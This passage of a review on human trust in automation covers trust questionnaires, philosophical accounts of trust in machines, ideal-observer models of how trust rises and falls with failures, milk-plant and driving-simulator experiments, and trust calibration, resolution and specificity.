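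Trust may still affect reliance in these cases. The operator at the tank would have used the controller if she had had another minute. But the cases show that trust is only one of several causes of reliance, so researchers who define trust as reliance can no longer ask how much of the reliance is due to trust.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three categories, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. An operator might trust the pump controller because it has held the pressure steady for two years, because she understands how it calculates the valve setting, or because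 she knows its designers meant it for plants like hers.

These headings correspond to three qualities that Mayer and his co-authors named as grounds for trusting a person: ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance matches ability fairly directly. Integrity means sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and Lee and See match it with process because an algorithm is something like a principle that a machine follows consistently. Benevolence means having motives that favour the trusting person's interests, which they match with purpose.

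The match between benevolence and purpose is the weakest of the three. Unlike a friend, a pump controller has no intentions of its own, so any goodwill behind it belongs to its designers. Lee and See accept that operators often need to be told what the designers intended before they trust automation on this basis. Purpose also covers whether the system suits its use, and good intentions don't guarantee that. Well-meaning designers can make a controller that is wrong for the plant where it is later installed. Kohn and colleagues likewise say that this part of Mayer's model fits automation less well than the rest does.

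People also infer one kind of information from another. Years of good performance suggest that the algorithm is sound, and an operator who understands the algorithm can estimate how it will perform in conditions she has never seen. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had years of evidence that their GPS performed reliably. Knowledge of process would have helped them, because an officer who understood that the receiver and the autopilot were using the same compass and speed readings would have known that a silent alarm proved very little.

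### Twelve statements about a machine

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so most researchers ask people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. Many researchers write their own, and Kohn and colleagues found that these often have just one question, roughly "how much do you trust this system?" The most popular published questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000).

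Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, the respondent is suspicious of it, the respondent is wary of it, and its action will do harm. The other seven are positive and include "I am confident in the system", "The system has integrity", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system".

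Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe how they arrived at these statements. Earlier questionnaires had started from their authors' theories, and the team wanted to start from what ordinary speakers mean by trust. They ran three studies:

- Seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust, and sorted 138 words by whether they had anything to do with trust. After dropping some words and adding others, the team had 96.
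- A further 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people, and some for trust in automated systems.
- Another thirty people compared the thirty most relevant words in pairs, 435 pairs each, and rated how similar the two words were. The team grouped similar words into clusters and wrote the twelve statements from the clusters for automated systems.

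In the rating study, words' average scores for trust and distrust had a correlation of about -0.95. At -1, a word's trust score would exactly determine its distrust score, with one falling as the other rose. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so a single scale can measure both.

The correlation is between the meanings of words, not between people's feelings, so it doesn't show that a person can't both trust and distrust the same machine. "Love" and "hate" have opposite meanings, but a person can feel both towards the same brother. A pilot might be confident that an autopilot will hold altitude and also wary of what it does in icing. None of the three studies could have detected such a mixture, because their participants didn't use or judge an actual machine.

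Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on people's judgements of AI. In their experiment, 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. A model with one scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly. The fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate quantities. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues, on automation in general, had also found that the two were separate.

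The difference affects the scores. Many researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all twelve. A respondent who marks 6 for every statement, because she thinks the system is both capable and sinister, gets a score of 4.3. Somebody with no opinion who marks 4 throughout gets 4.0. Their scores are almost the same, although the first respondent has strong and conflicting views. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) makes the same objection to reversing the answers.

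Trust and distrust might still appear as two quantities partly because of the wording. Negatively worded statements often cluster in questionnaires on any subject, and here all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. So the evidence against the single scale is stronger than the evidence for two separate states of mind.

The statements also cover several different things. "The system is reliable" expresses a belief about the machine, "I am wary of the system" expresses a feeling, and "I am familiar with the system" describes experience, which can lead to trust or destroy it. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction point out that the article never defines trust, does not explain how the words tested in the study became the published statements, and gives no test of reliability or validity. Gutzwiller, Chiou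 and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original questionnaire skews answers towards the positive end, which is a problem when people use it to find out whether users trust a system too much.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) defend the questionnaire in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They gave 270 people short descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app, some performing well and some badly. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that performed well. In a second study with another 270 people, they varied whether the system acted with integrity and found differences about as large. The scores were also a better predictor of how far people intended to use the systems than age, education or a general tendency to trust machines. Three of the questionnaire's twelve statements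 worked nearly as well as the full set, which is useful to researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly during a task.

This is fair evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. But McGrath's participants only read about the systems, then reported their trust and their intentions on the same form. People like to give consistent answers, so the link between trust and use probably looks stronger here than it would be in a control room.

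### Watching what people do

Researchers who doubt questionnaires often record behaviour instead: how often people hand a task to the automation, follow its advice, check its work or step in, and how long they hesitate. These measures don't depend on people knowing what they themselves think. In Mayer's model, trust comes before risk-taking, and Kohn and colleagues class most of these measures as risk-taking. Scharowski and colleagues say outright that a study of reliance alone hasn't measured trust.

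Agreement with a machine is hard to interpret. A doctor who gives the same diagnosis as a computer may have followed it or reached the diagnosis on her own. Researchers therefore often ask people to answer first, show them the machine's advice, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. A changed answer shows that the advice had an effect, but it doesn't show why the person changed it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can make the same choice when one thinks highly of the system and the other doesn't.

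Physiological measures have a similar weakness. Heart rate and the skin's electrical activity respond to perceived risk as well as to trust, according to Kohn and colleagues. A pilot's heart may therefore race because she distrusts the autopilot or only because she is landing in a storm.

People who trust automation more than others do don't necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the average correlation across people between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, was "quite low". The link once looked strong because Muir and Moray's laboratory operators used the automation more when they trusted it more.

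The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Participants rated their trust in an AI assistant after each interaction. The researchers grouped the interactions by the latest trust rating and calculated how often participants accepted the assistant's help in each group. Trust and acceptance correlated at 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task.

These results are compatible, because a correlation between group averages can be far higher than one between individuals. Suppose people accept advice 40 percent of the time when their trust is low, 50 percent when it is middling and 60 percent when it is high. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but knowing that one person's trust is high barely helps predict whether she will accept the next piece of advice. So a designer can reasonably expect that raising trust will raise reliance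 across thousands of users, but an airline can't use a pilot's questionnaire to predict whether she will take over from the autopilot on a particular flight.

The strength of the link also depends on the situation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) cites work in which the link grew stronger as military systems became more complex and situations more novel. We would expect this from Lee and See's account, since they think trust guides people mainly when the automation is too complex to understand fully. An operator who knows exactly what a thermostat will do has little need to trust it.

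### Betrayal and disappointment

Every measure so far assumes that people can trust a machine, which many philosophers deny. They use "reliance" more broadly than human factors researchers do, to include the attitude of counting on something as well as the behaviour. They think trust requires more than this attitude.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that people can be betrayed when they trust somebody, but only disappointed when they merely rely on something. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill. Their belief in his reliability was very well founded, but it wasn't trust in Baier's sense.

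*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes an example from Katherine Hawley that compares a friend with a shelf. If a friend agrees to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and ask for an apology. If a shelf collapses and breaks the vase, the owner may be upset, but feeling betrayed by the shelf would be inappropriate.

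Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies three accounts of trust to AI. On the rational account, to trust something is to judge that it will probably behave as one wants. The affective account adds the belief that the trusted party has goodwill, and the normative account adds the belief that the trusted party is responsible for what it does. Ryan argues that AI meets only the conditions of the rational account, because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible. He thinks the rational account describes only reliance, so he concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people responsible for it.

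By Ryan's standard, neither Lee and See's definition nor the one MITRE uses is a definition of trust. Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Human factors researchers never claimed that an autopilot has goodwill, and Ryan doesn't deny that pilots have expectations of autopilots. But the philosophers are right that people speak of trusting their friends in a sense that goes beyond expecting them to be reliable. For example, a shopkeeper with cameras over the till may be certain that her assistant won't steal, but he could still complain that she doesn't trust him.

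### Replies to the philosophers

eCampusOntario's *The Elephant in the Room*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientist Stephen Marsh, argues that a trusted party doesn't even have to know that anyone trusts it. People trust governments and companies that have never heard of them, and they trust horses and dogs. The examples of governments and companies don't help much, since a company can have duties to customers whose names it doesn't know. The animals are better examples. A rider can trust a horse not to bolt although the horse has promised nothing, and few people would correct her choice of word. A defender of Baier could answer that a horse is at least capable of affection.

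Marsh also points to experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in the 1990s. People who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they entered their ratings on it than when they used a different computer, as if to spare its feelings, though they knew it was a machine. Marsh infers that people will think about technology in terms of trust whether or not they should. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute Hawley's claim that feeling betrayed by a shelf is inappropriate, because people can feel betrayed even when it is inappropriate.

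C. Thi Nguyen replies with a different account of trust in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). For Nguyen, a person trusts something when she relies on it and stops asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she climbs without thinking about whether it will hold. Many people have the same attitude towards online calendars and search engines. Nguyen thinks this attitude can explain why people feel betrayed by things, since they treat what they trust in this way almost as part of themselves.

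Nguyen's account fits the *Royal Majesty* case well, since the second officer was readier to doubt the radar than the GPS. It also fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitor automation less when they trust it more. But Nguyen defines trust differently from Lee and See. A pilot who expects the autopilot to work perfectly, and checks it every few minutes because the rules require it, trusts it a great deal by Lee and See's definition. She may trust it very little by Nguyen's if she asks herself at each check whether it is still working. Someone too tired to question the machine could meet Nguyen's definition without having much confidence in it. To study trust in his sense, researchers would do better to count how often people check a system than to ask how reliable they think it is.

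Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes considered in 2010 whether the notion of "trustworthy technology" makes sense. If trust is just a rational judgement about what something will do, people can trust technology, but "trustworthy" then means in principle no more than "reliable". If trust means crediting the other party with suitable motives, it doesn't straightforwardly apply to machines, even to intelligent systems that interact with their users. They don't rule out a notion of trustworthy technology, but they argue that it would have to be very different from trustworthiness between people, and that anyone who uses the phrase must explain what it means beyond reliability. Trustworthiness as MITRE and Tate use the term meets this requirement, because it also covers a system's authority or how people will use it.

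People who say they trust a machine may really trust the people behind it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that trust is a relationship between peers, and that AI is only a set of techniques for developing software. A company, however, can make and break promises. Lee and See's "purpose" already refers to the designers' intentions, and one of the questionnaires that Kohn and colleagues reviewed has a separate set of questions on the developers' intentions. Lee and See also report that people trust engineers largely because of the education and regulation behind the profession, so a passenger might trust an aircraft in this way without knowing the name of anyone who built it.

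This explains betrayal well. If a carmaker hides a defect in its brakes, drivers can fairly say that the company betrayed them, but it would be odd to say that the brakes did. Marsh objects that nobody may be to blame when a system learns after its release. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that soon began posting racist messages. But Microsoft apologised, and it could be responsible for choosing to release a program that learned from strangers even if it foresaw none of the messages.

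The view fails as a complete account of trust in automation, though, because people's trust in a company can differ from their expectations of its product. A driver can think a carmaker is greedy and dishonest and still feel safe with its brakes. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept trusting the displayed position, and nothing suggests they were thinking about the receiver's manufacturer.

### What human factors can keep

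Most findings about trust in automation don't depend on how this argument is settled. People's expectations of machines affect how closely they monitor the machines' work, whether or not those expectations are called trust. This was true of the officers of the *Royal Majesty* before it ran aground. If Ryan is right, researchers could replace "trust" with "confidence" throughout their papers without changing their results. The claim that this state belongs to people and not to the system would still hold, because confidence, like trust, is not part of a GPS receiver.

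Conclusions that researchers borrowed from trust between people are less secure. If a machine can't deceive anyone, a respondent asked how "deceptive" or "underhanded" it is must either answer about its makers or treat the question as a metaphor, and the researcher can't tell which. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that Kohn and colleagues describe, avoids some of this ambiguity by letting people skip any question that doesn't apply to the machine.

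McGrath's studies include a small test of whether trust in machines resembles trust in people. Participants reported how readily they trust other people in general. This tendency had no significant relationship with trust in any of the three systems when the descriptions differed in how well the system performed. When the descriptions differed in the system's integrity, the tendency predicted trust in the virtual assistant and, among people who read about the honest version, in a flight-booking app. It did not predict trust in the self-driving car. These are scattered results from short written descriptions. If they hold up, people may judge a machine somewhat as they judge a person when its honesty is in question, and mostly as equipment when the only issue is whether it works.

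## How experience of a system raises, lowers and restores trust

People learn what to expect of a machine largely by using it and seeing what happens. One way to judge how well they learn is to compare them with an ideal observer, an imaginary person whose only aim is to estimate how often the machine works and who applies probability theory perfectly to her evidence.

Suppose she is watching an automatic pump controller that either works or fails on each run, with the same unknown chance of working every time. Her *prior* is her view of that chance before the first run. If she has no idea how good the controller is, she can treat every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. By Bayes's theorem, the reliability she should expect after any series of runs is then

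(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2).

Before the first run this gives 1/2. After 50 successes in a row it gives 51/52, or 98.1 percent. If the next run fails, it gives 51/53, or 96.2 percent.

The failure lowers her estimate by nearly two percentage points, whereas one more success would have raised it by only 0.04 of a point. She would have to see another 51 successes in a row to return to 98.1 percent. So when a machine's record is good, even an unbiased observer reacts far more strongly to a failure than to a success, and recovers from it slowly. Researchers often report both tendencies in people, and neither alone shows that people are being unreasonable.

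Trust also depends on a person's prior. An operator who has worked with good controllers might have a prior worth 9 successes and 1 failure, and so expect a new controller to work 90 percent of the time. A colleague with the opposite experience, worth 1 success and 9 failures, would expect 10 percent. If both then watch the controller succeed ten times, the first will expect 19/20, or 95 percent, and the second 11/20, or 55 percent. Both have updated correctly on the same runs, but they are still 40 points apart. After a hundred successes the gap would be about 7 points.

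These calculations assume that the observer sees every result and that the machine never changes. Real operators often can't count on either.

### Faults in a simulated milk plant

The classic experiments on faults used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied how operators respond to faults and choose between manual and automatic control. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked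 and fell sharply after each fault.

Trust fell and recovered gradually. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the changes fairly well, which means that trust changes faster the further it is from its new level, in proportion to the distance. Most of the change therefore comes early. If a fault has pushed an operator's trust 30 points below its usual level, and each good trial closes a third of the remaining gap, her trust will be 20 points below that level after one trial, about 13 after two and about 9 after three.

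Trust also depended on the kind of fault. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered. With a permanent fault, it fell until the operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. This makes sense if operators care about processing the milk, because they can correct a constant error. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 percent too much can ask for 100 litres when she wants 110, but she can't do this if the pump's error changes each time.

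However, trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller was working. The pessimistic operator in the earlier example has the same problem. Her estimate rose to 55 percent only because she watched the controller succeed ten times. If she expects it to fail nine times in ten, she will probably run the pump by hand and never see those successes, so her estimate will stay at 10 percent however good the controller is.

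This feedback can turn a small difference in trust between two people into a large one. If one operator trusts the controller just enough to try it and another doesn't, only the first gets evidence that it works. Lee and See think this may be why people in these experiments differed so much and why some settled into fully automatic or fully manual control. The problem is less serious with automation that only supplies information. A program that marks possible targets on a screen keeps marking them even if the operator ignores it, so she can still find out that it is usually right.

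### The operator's confidence in herself

Operators decide whether to use automation partly by comparing it with themselves, so their experience of their own performance also matters. For his doctorate, John Lee ran four experiments with the simulated plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). In the second, he predicted how much operators would use the three automatic controllers from their trust, their self-confidence and each person's bias towards automatic or manual control. The model explained 61 to 87 percent of the variation, and it also worked in the third experiment, which used different faults. But part of its accuracy came from the individual biases, which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation and not to how this plant had behaved.

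Self-confidence also affects how people react to a machine's errors. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the city have a good alternative to the aid, so they might reasonably stop using it when drivers in an unfamiliar city would not. Their larger drop in trust is harder to justify, because the same errors are equally good evidence about the aid's reliability in both cities. It may still be reasonable, since a driver who knows the streets will notice mistakes that a stranger misses.

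People aren't always good judges of their own ability, either. In another study that Lee and See cite, the researchers based an automatic system's performance on the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the system.

### How far distrust spreads

When one part of a machine fails, its operator has to decide what to infer about the other parts. Muir and Moray studied this with another simulated milk plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation to repeat their work and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Milk flows from a vat through a heater to a valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees to the output, cooler milk back to the start, and hotter milk,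 which has burnt, to waste. The operator runs the heater by hand but can leave the pump to an automatic controller.

The experimenters varied the pump and its display separately. The pump delivered exactly the amount the operator requested, 10 percent more, or an amount with a random error. The display was accurate, 10 percent too high, or randomly wrong. The three pumps and three displays combined to make nine plants, and each participant worked with all nine.

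Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. This reaction has some justification, because a harmless error is still evidence about the pump, and the next error might not be harmless. Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component came to distrust another function of the same component, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Similarly, Lee and Moray found that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

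This is roughly what an ideal observer would do. Two functions of one pump probably share parts, so whatever broke one may well affect the other. But operators can't always tell which components are independent. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver and autopilot, for example, looked like separate devices but were making the same error.

Another of Muir and Moray's results has held up less well. They had expected people to trust a machine first because it was predictable, then because it seemed dependable, and finally because they had faith that it would cope with new situations. They found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start and predictability only at the end. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, who each trained for at least eight sessions. Dependability, meaning how far the students could count on the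 pump to do its job, was the best predictor from the start. It was generally the best predictor in two further experiments, one with engineering students and one in a driving simulator.

FORRT's database of replications lists the published version of Lee's repeat as failed, in its entry for the original paper, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. That label is too broad, because Lee still found that trust grew as people used the machine and that it could recover from a fault after error-free use, although faults had rather small effects on trust in the milk plant. The order of faith, dependability and predictability did not replicate, but that result was always delicate. A person who rates a pump as dependable will usually rate it as predictable too, so with a dozen participants, small differences in the ratings can change which one predicts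 trust best.

### Do people overreact to failures?

Failures generally lower trust more than successes raise it. Yang and her co-authors confirmed this in a task where failures were common. Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid suggested one of the two, and they made their final choice. The computer told them whether they were right, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was correct 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

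As expected, the aid's failures had more effect than its successes, but they would for an ideal observer too. If an observer has a settled estimate that an aid is 80 percent reliable, a failure should move that estimate four times as far as a success does, because successes are four times as common. For an aid that is 90 percent reliable, the ratio is nine to one. To show that people overreact to failures, researchers need to show that people give them more weight than these ratios justify.

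Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to test that. Their model resembles the ideal observer's formula, except that each success adds *w*ₛ to the success count and each failure adds *w*ᶠ to the failure count. Predicted trust is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts. For an ideal observer, *w*ₛ and *w*ᶠ are equal. Guo and Yang estimated both for each of 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats and had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, *w*ᶠ was larger than *w*ₛ.

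The consequences last. If a machine has a constant reliability *r*, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*ᶠ).

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set *w*ₛ at 20 and *w*ᶠ at 50. With those values, trust in a machine that works 90 percent of the time settles at 18/23, or about 78 percent, and further experience does not raise it to 90 percent.

Whether that gap is a mistake depends on what people mean by their ratings. The participants were rating trust, and a missed threat may matter more to them than a correct detection. Someone who sharply lowers her rating of a drone after a miss could still have an accurate idea of how often it misses. Her rating would then be closer to a judgement of the drone's trustworthiness, which takes into account how serious a failure is, than to an estimate of its reliability.

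The model predicts people's ratings well, with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100, but it fits some people better than others. Guo and Yang distinguish three types of people: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Judging by the names, only the first type updates in the orderly way the formula describes.

Yang and her co-authors found two other patterns that look more like errors. When the aid was wrong, participants' trust fell further if their own final answer was also wrong. The researchers call this outcome bias, because the aid's mistake was the same whether or not the participant accepted it. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, which the researchers call a contrast effect.

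The contrast effect may be sensible. If a participant got a picture wrong, it was probably a hard one, and an aid that gets hard pictures right deserves more credit. Outcome bias is harder to justify, but the experiment doesn't prove that the bad outcome caused the larger drop in trust. The experimenters couldn't randomly assign participants to follow the wrong advice. Those who followed it may have trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust had more room to drop.

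### First impressions

The order of successes and failures affects people's trust, although it makes no difference to the ideal observer, whose formula contains only the number of each. Lee and See report that when automation was unreliable at first and then improved, people continued to trust it less and rely on it less. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

An observer who thought the machine might be changing would have good reason to give more weight to recent results, whereas people who hold on to a first impression give more weight to early ones. The feedback described earlier could explain some of this, since a person who gives up on a machine after early failures won't see it improve.

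Early failures also lower trust because many people expect automation to be nearly perfect and are inclined to reject it when it isn't. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An ideal observer would choose whichever had the lower error rate, but someone who expects perfection will reject the algorithm as soon as it makes a mistake, and may then rely on a person who makes more mistakes.

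Some studies have found that trust drops steeply when reliability falls below a certain level, but Lee and See cite estimates of 90, 70 and 60 percent for different systems. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the level below which people should stop using automation at about 70 percent, because using it below that level may make performance worse. If trust in a system collapses at 90 percent, its users may be giving up useful help.

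### Winning trust back

Trust has recovered faster in experiments with simulated cars than it did in Lee and Moray's milk plant. In one experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Halfway through, about half of them experienced a malfunction in which the car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the next successful manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, their trust did not differ significantly from that of the people whose car had worked throughout.

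According to the ideal observer's formula, one success shouldn't cancel out one failure when the record has been good. But the drivers learned from the malfunction that the car could fail and that it stopped safely when it did. They had also experienced a harmless malfunction during practice. The result might have been different if the car had veered towards a lorry, and no simulator can make people afraid of being killed. Jieun Lee concluded from her experiments that people pay more attention to whether a failure brings a critical risk than to what type of failure it is, which is another reason not to assume that trust would return so quickly on a real road.

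A second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether explaining a malfunction in advance would help preserve trust. The researchers told some drivers that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop. These drivers also experienced a malfunction during practice. When the malfunction came during the main drive, their trust barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.7, while the trust of drivers without this preparation fell from 5.6 to 5.1. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start, which should encourage manufacturers who worry that honesty will put customers off. But each group had only about a dozen people, and because the prepared drivers had both the explanation and the practice, the experiment can't show which helped.

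An explanation can be useful to an ideal observer too, if it helps her predict when the failure will happen again. Once she knows the car has trouble with white trucks, she can expect less from it near one and more on an empty road. Lee and See cite a similar finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

But explanations and reassurances can also raise trust that ought to stay low. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that telling people why an automated aid might make mistakes increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. Perhaps people feel that an error they understand is under control. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect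 by misleading people about the alarm.

Anyone who wants to repair trust should first find out whether it has fallen too far. An ideal observer learns nothing from a manufacturer's apology about whether the sensor will fail again, but does learn something from a promise to replace the sensor if the manufacturer has kept such promises before. Lee and See report from research on organisations that formal guarantees, such as rules and legal measures, do little to restore trust between people when somebody has violated their fundamental values, and can make matters worse. This finding may not apply much to a faulty pump, but it could well apply to a company that hid the fault.

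### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

People in these experiments could usually tell when the machine had failed, and Yang's participants found out within seconds. Users of many real systems get much poorer feedback.

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students play a mining game in which they earned minerals by keeping the mouse on a moving box. The students could earn a bonus whenever a cart in a hidden window was full, but they had to leave the main task to look. An automated alarm signaled when to check. Its four versions were equally good at distinguishing full carts from others but had different thresholds. The most sensitive version detected 91 percent of full carts and gave a false alarm for 15 percent of the rest, while the least sensitive detected 67 percent and gave a false alarm for 3 percent.

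The students responded to about 97 percent of alarms, with no significant difference between the versions. The least sensitive alarm failed to sound for a third of full carts, but students who had it did not check on their own initiative any more often than the others. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that participants paid attention to how often the alarm sounded and not to how accurate it was.

Answering nearly every alarm was a good policy for the students, because looking at the cart took a few seconds and most alarms were correct. But the game gave them no feedback on the carts they had missed, so somebody could use such an alarm for a long time, with good results, and still not know how much it fails to detect.

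Experience can mislead people even about whether a tool helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. They took longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show whether later ones save time. The gap between belief and measurement matters here because these were experts judging their own work.

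Such a mistake could survive a lot of experience, because a programmer who finishes a task with an AI tool doesn't see how long it would have taken her without the tool. She sees code appear quickly, and she may not add up the minutes she spends waiting, checking and correcting. The ideal observer's formula requires a count of successes and failures, but nobody shows her the failures. METR could count the failures only by randomly assigning tasks to the two conditions and timing them.

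Even somebody who sees every result can misjudge a machine's reliability if the machine changes. Suppose the pump controller has succeeded 50 times in a row when a software update cuts its reliability to 50 percent, and it then fails five of its next ten runs. An observer who doesn't know about the update will add these runs to the old record and expect a reliability of 56/62, or about 90 percent. One who knows about the update and starts again from a uniform prior will expect 50 percent.

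Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely a person's trust follows changes in what the automation can do. Higher specificity isn't always better. An operator whose trust follows the last few runs will notice a bad update quickly, but she will also lose confidence in a good controller whenever it fails a few times by chance. Telling her when the software has changed could help her both notice bad updates and keep her confidence in a good controller.

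## When trust is appropriate

Lee and See judge how appropriate trust is by its calibration, resolution and specificity. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone's trust can follow every change in a machine and still be too high or too low.

*Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the automation. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode as much as it deserves. Specificity can also be temporal, meaning that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

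Lee and See show calibration and resolution on a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. A diagonal line marks calibrated trust, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution appears as a range of capability and the range of trust that corresponds to it. It is good when the two ranges are equal and poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. The graph doesn't show specificity, which would require a separate point for each function and each moment.

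Suppose we measure both trust and reliability from 0 to 100, and a woman's trust rises only from 70 to 75 as a system's reliability rises from 50 to 100. Her trust matches the system's reliability at about 72, so she is perfectly calibrated there, but only by coincidence, because her trust barely changes with reliability.

Real people seem to have a milder form of this problem. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that people generally trust a system more when it is more reliable. But in some studies people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little, the pattern that poor resolution produces on the graph.

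Evidence is mixed on whether people limit their distrust to the component that is faulty. In the milk plant experiments, distrust of a faulty component did not spread to independent ones. But in another study, the failure of a subsystem lowered trust in the whole system, and in a third, a single inaccurate system led people to trust similar but independent systems less and check them more.

### Why calibration is not enough

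Suppose a clerk at an insurance company sends each incoming claim to one of two departments, and a computer aid recommends which. The aid is right about 90 percent of routine claims, which are 80 percent of the total, and about 60 percent of unusual ones. The clerk on her own is right about 80 percent of both. Out of a thousand claims:

- If she always follows the aid, 720 routine claims and 120 unusual ones go to the right department, which is 84 percent of the total.
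- If she never follows it, she gets 80 percent right.
- If she follows it only on routine claims, 720 routine claims and 160 unusual ones go to the right department, which is 88 percent.

A clerk who believes that the aid is "84 percent reliable" is perfectly calibrated, because that is its overall accuracy. She knows that her own accuracy is only 80 percent, so she follows the aid every time, which leads to 40 avoidable errors per thousand claims. Her belief is true of the aid's work as a whole but not of its work on either kind of claim. Her trust lacks specificity, and Lee and See would call this a lack of temporal specificity, because they use that term to cover changes in the situation.

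Specificity without resolution would not help the clerk. If she expects the aid to be right about 84.5 percent of routine claims and 82 percent of unusual ones, she distinguishes between the two types, and her average expectation is still 84 percent. But both figures are above 80 percent, so she would also follow the aid every time.

She must also recognise unusual claims. If she spots only half of them and follows the aid on the rest, she will get 86 percent right.

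### What a mistake costs

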